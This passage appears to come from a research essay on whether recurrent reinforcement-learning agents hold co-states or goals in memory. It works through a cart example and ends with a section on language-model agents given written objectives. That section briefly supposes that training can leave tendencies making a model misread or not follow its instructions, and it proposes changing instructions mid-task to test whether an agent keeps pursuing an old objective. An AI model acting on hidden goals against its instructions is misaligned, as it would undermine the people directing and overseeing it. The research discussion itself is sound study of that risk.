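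Leeftink and colleagues first argued that ordinary GRUs have the right mathematical structure to carry co-states. In a later revision, they say that neither the GRU nor the LSTM has this structure, and conclude that the training objective matters more than the type of network. Most agents in this literature are LSTMs or GRUs trained without such a loss, so these results give little reason to expect co-states in them.

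Beating the baseline is also weaker evidence than it appears. The baseline is linear in x, but a recurrent network with 64 units computes many nonlinear functions of its observations. A linear probe could combine these to approximate λ even if the network did not use λ, much as a decoder can extract win counts from an untrained network.

The loss increased the average return on a simulated cheetah whose velocity the agent could not observe, at every strength the researchers tried. It also improved the performance of the GRU, the LSTM and S6 on two simulated humanoid robots, and the networks whose co-states had become most readable on the neuron task gained the most. This suggests that having value information in memory is useful. But the pattern covers only three types of network and could easily be a coincidence, and an extra objective may help simply by making training more stable.

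Even if a hidden state did hold the co-state λ, this would fall short of a goal, as a small example shows. A cart on a line sets its own velocity, so dx/dt = u, and incurs a penalty of (x − m)² + u² per unit of time, where m is its target. The lowest remaining penalty is V = (x − m)², which gives λ = 2(x − m) and u = m − x. A cart at position 5 with its target at 3 has λ = 4 and moves left at speed 2, and so does a cart at position 2 with its target at 0. The co-state determines the cart's direction and speed but doesn't specify where to stop, and it falls to zero when the cart arrives. If a wall forced the agent to take a detour, the co-state would change direction to follow the new route, while the target would stay the same.

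In this example, λ changes at the rate −2(x − m), so the network needs the target m, or something equivalent, at every moment. If m is the same in every episode, training can build it into the weights as a constant, and the hidden state then holds only that goal's consequences. If m is new each time and the agent sees it only once, the hidden state has to preserve it. The co-state λ could help, since an agent that observes its position x can recover the target as m = x − λ/2. Leeftink and colleagues' neuron task is of the first kind because the resting point never changes.

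### Agents with written objectives

Language-model agents usually receive their objective as text that stays in their input while they work, so they are more like a Sokoban agent with visible targets than an agent that has to remember a reward. The program-writing models in Sen Sharma and colleagues' 2026 study of latent planning seemed to keep deriving the next part from their instructions, which fits this comparison. The distinction between a plan and the goal behind it still applies, and researchers can test it in the same way, by changing or removing the instructions partway through a task and seeing whether the agent continues towards the old objective. The mechanism may differ, since Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered only the DRC and acknowledge that transformers may learn a different algorithm. They also consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize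 a goal. A written objective does not settle that question, because training can still leave tendencies in the weights that affect how a model interprets its instructions, or whether it follows them.
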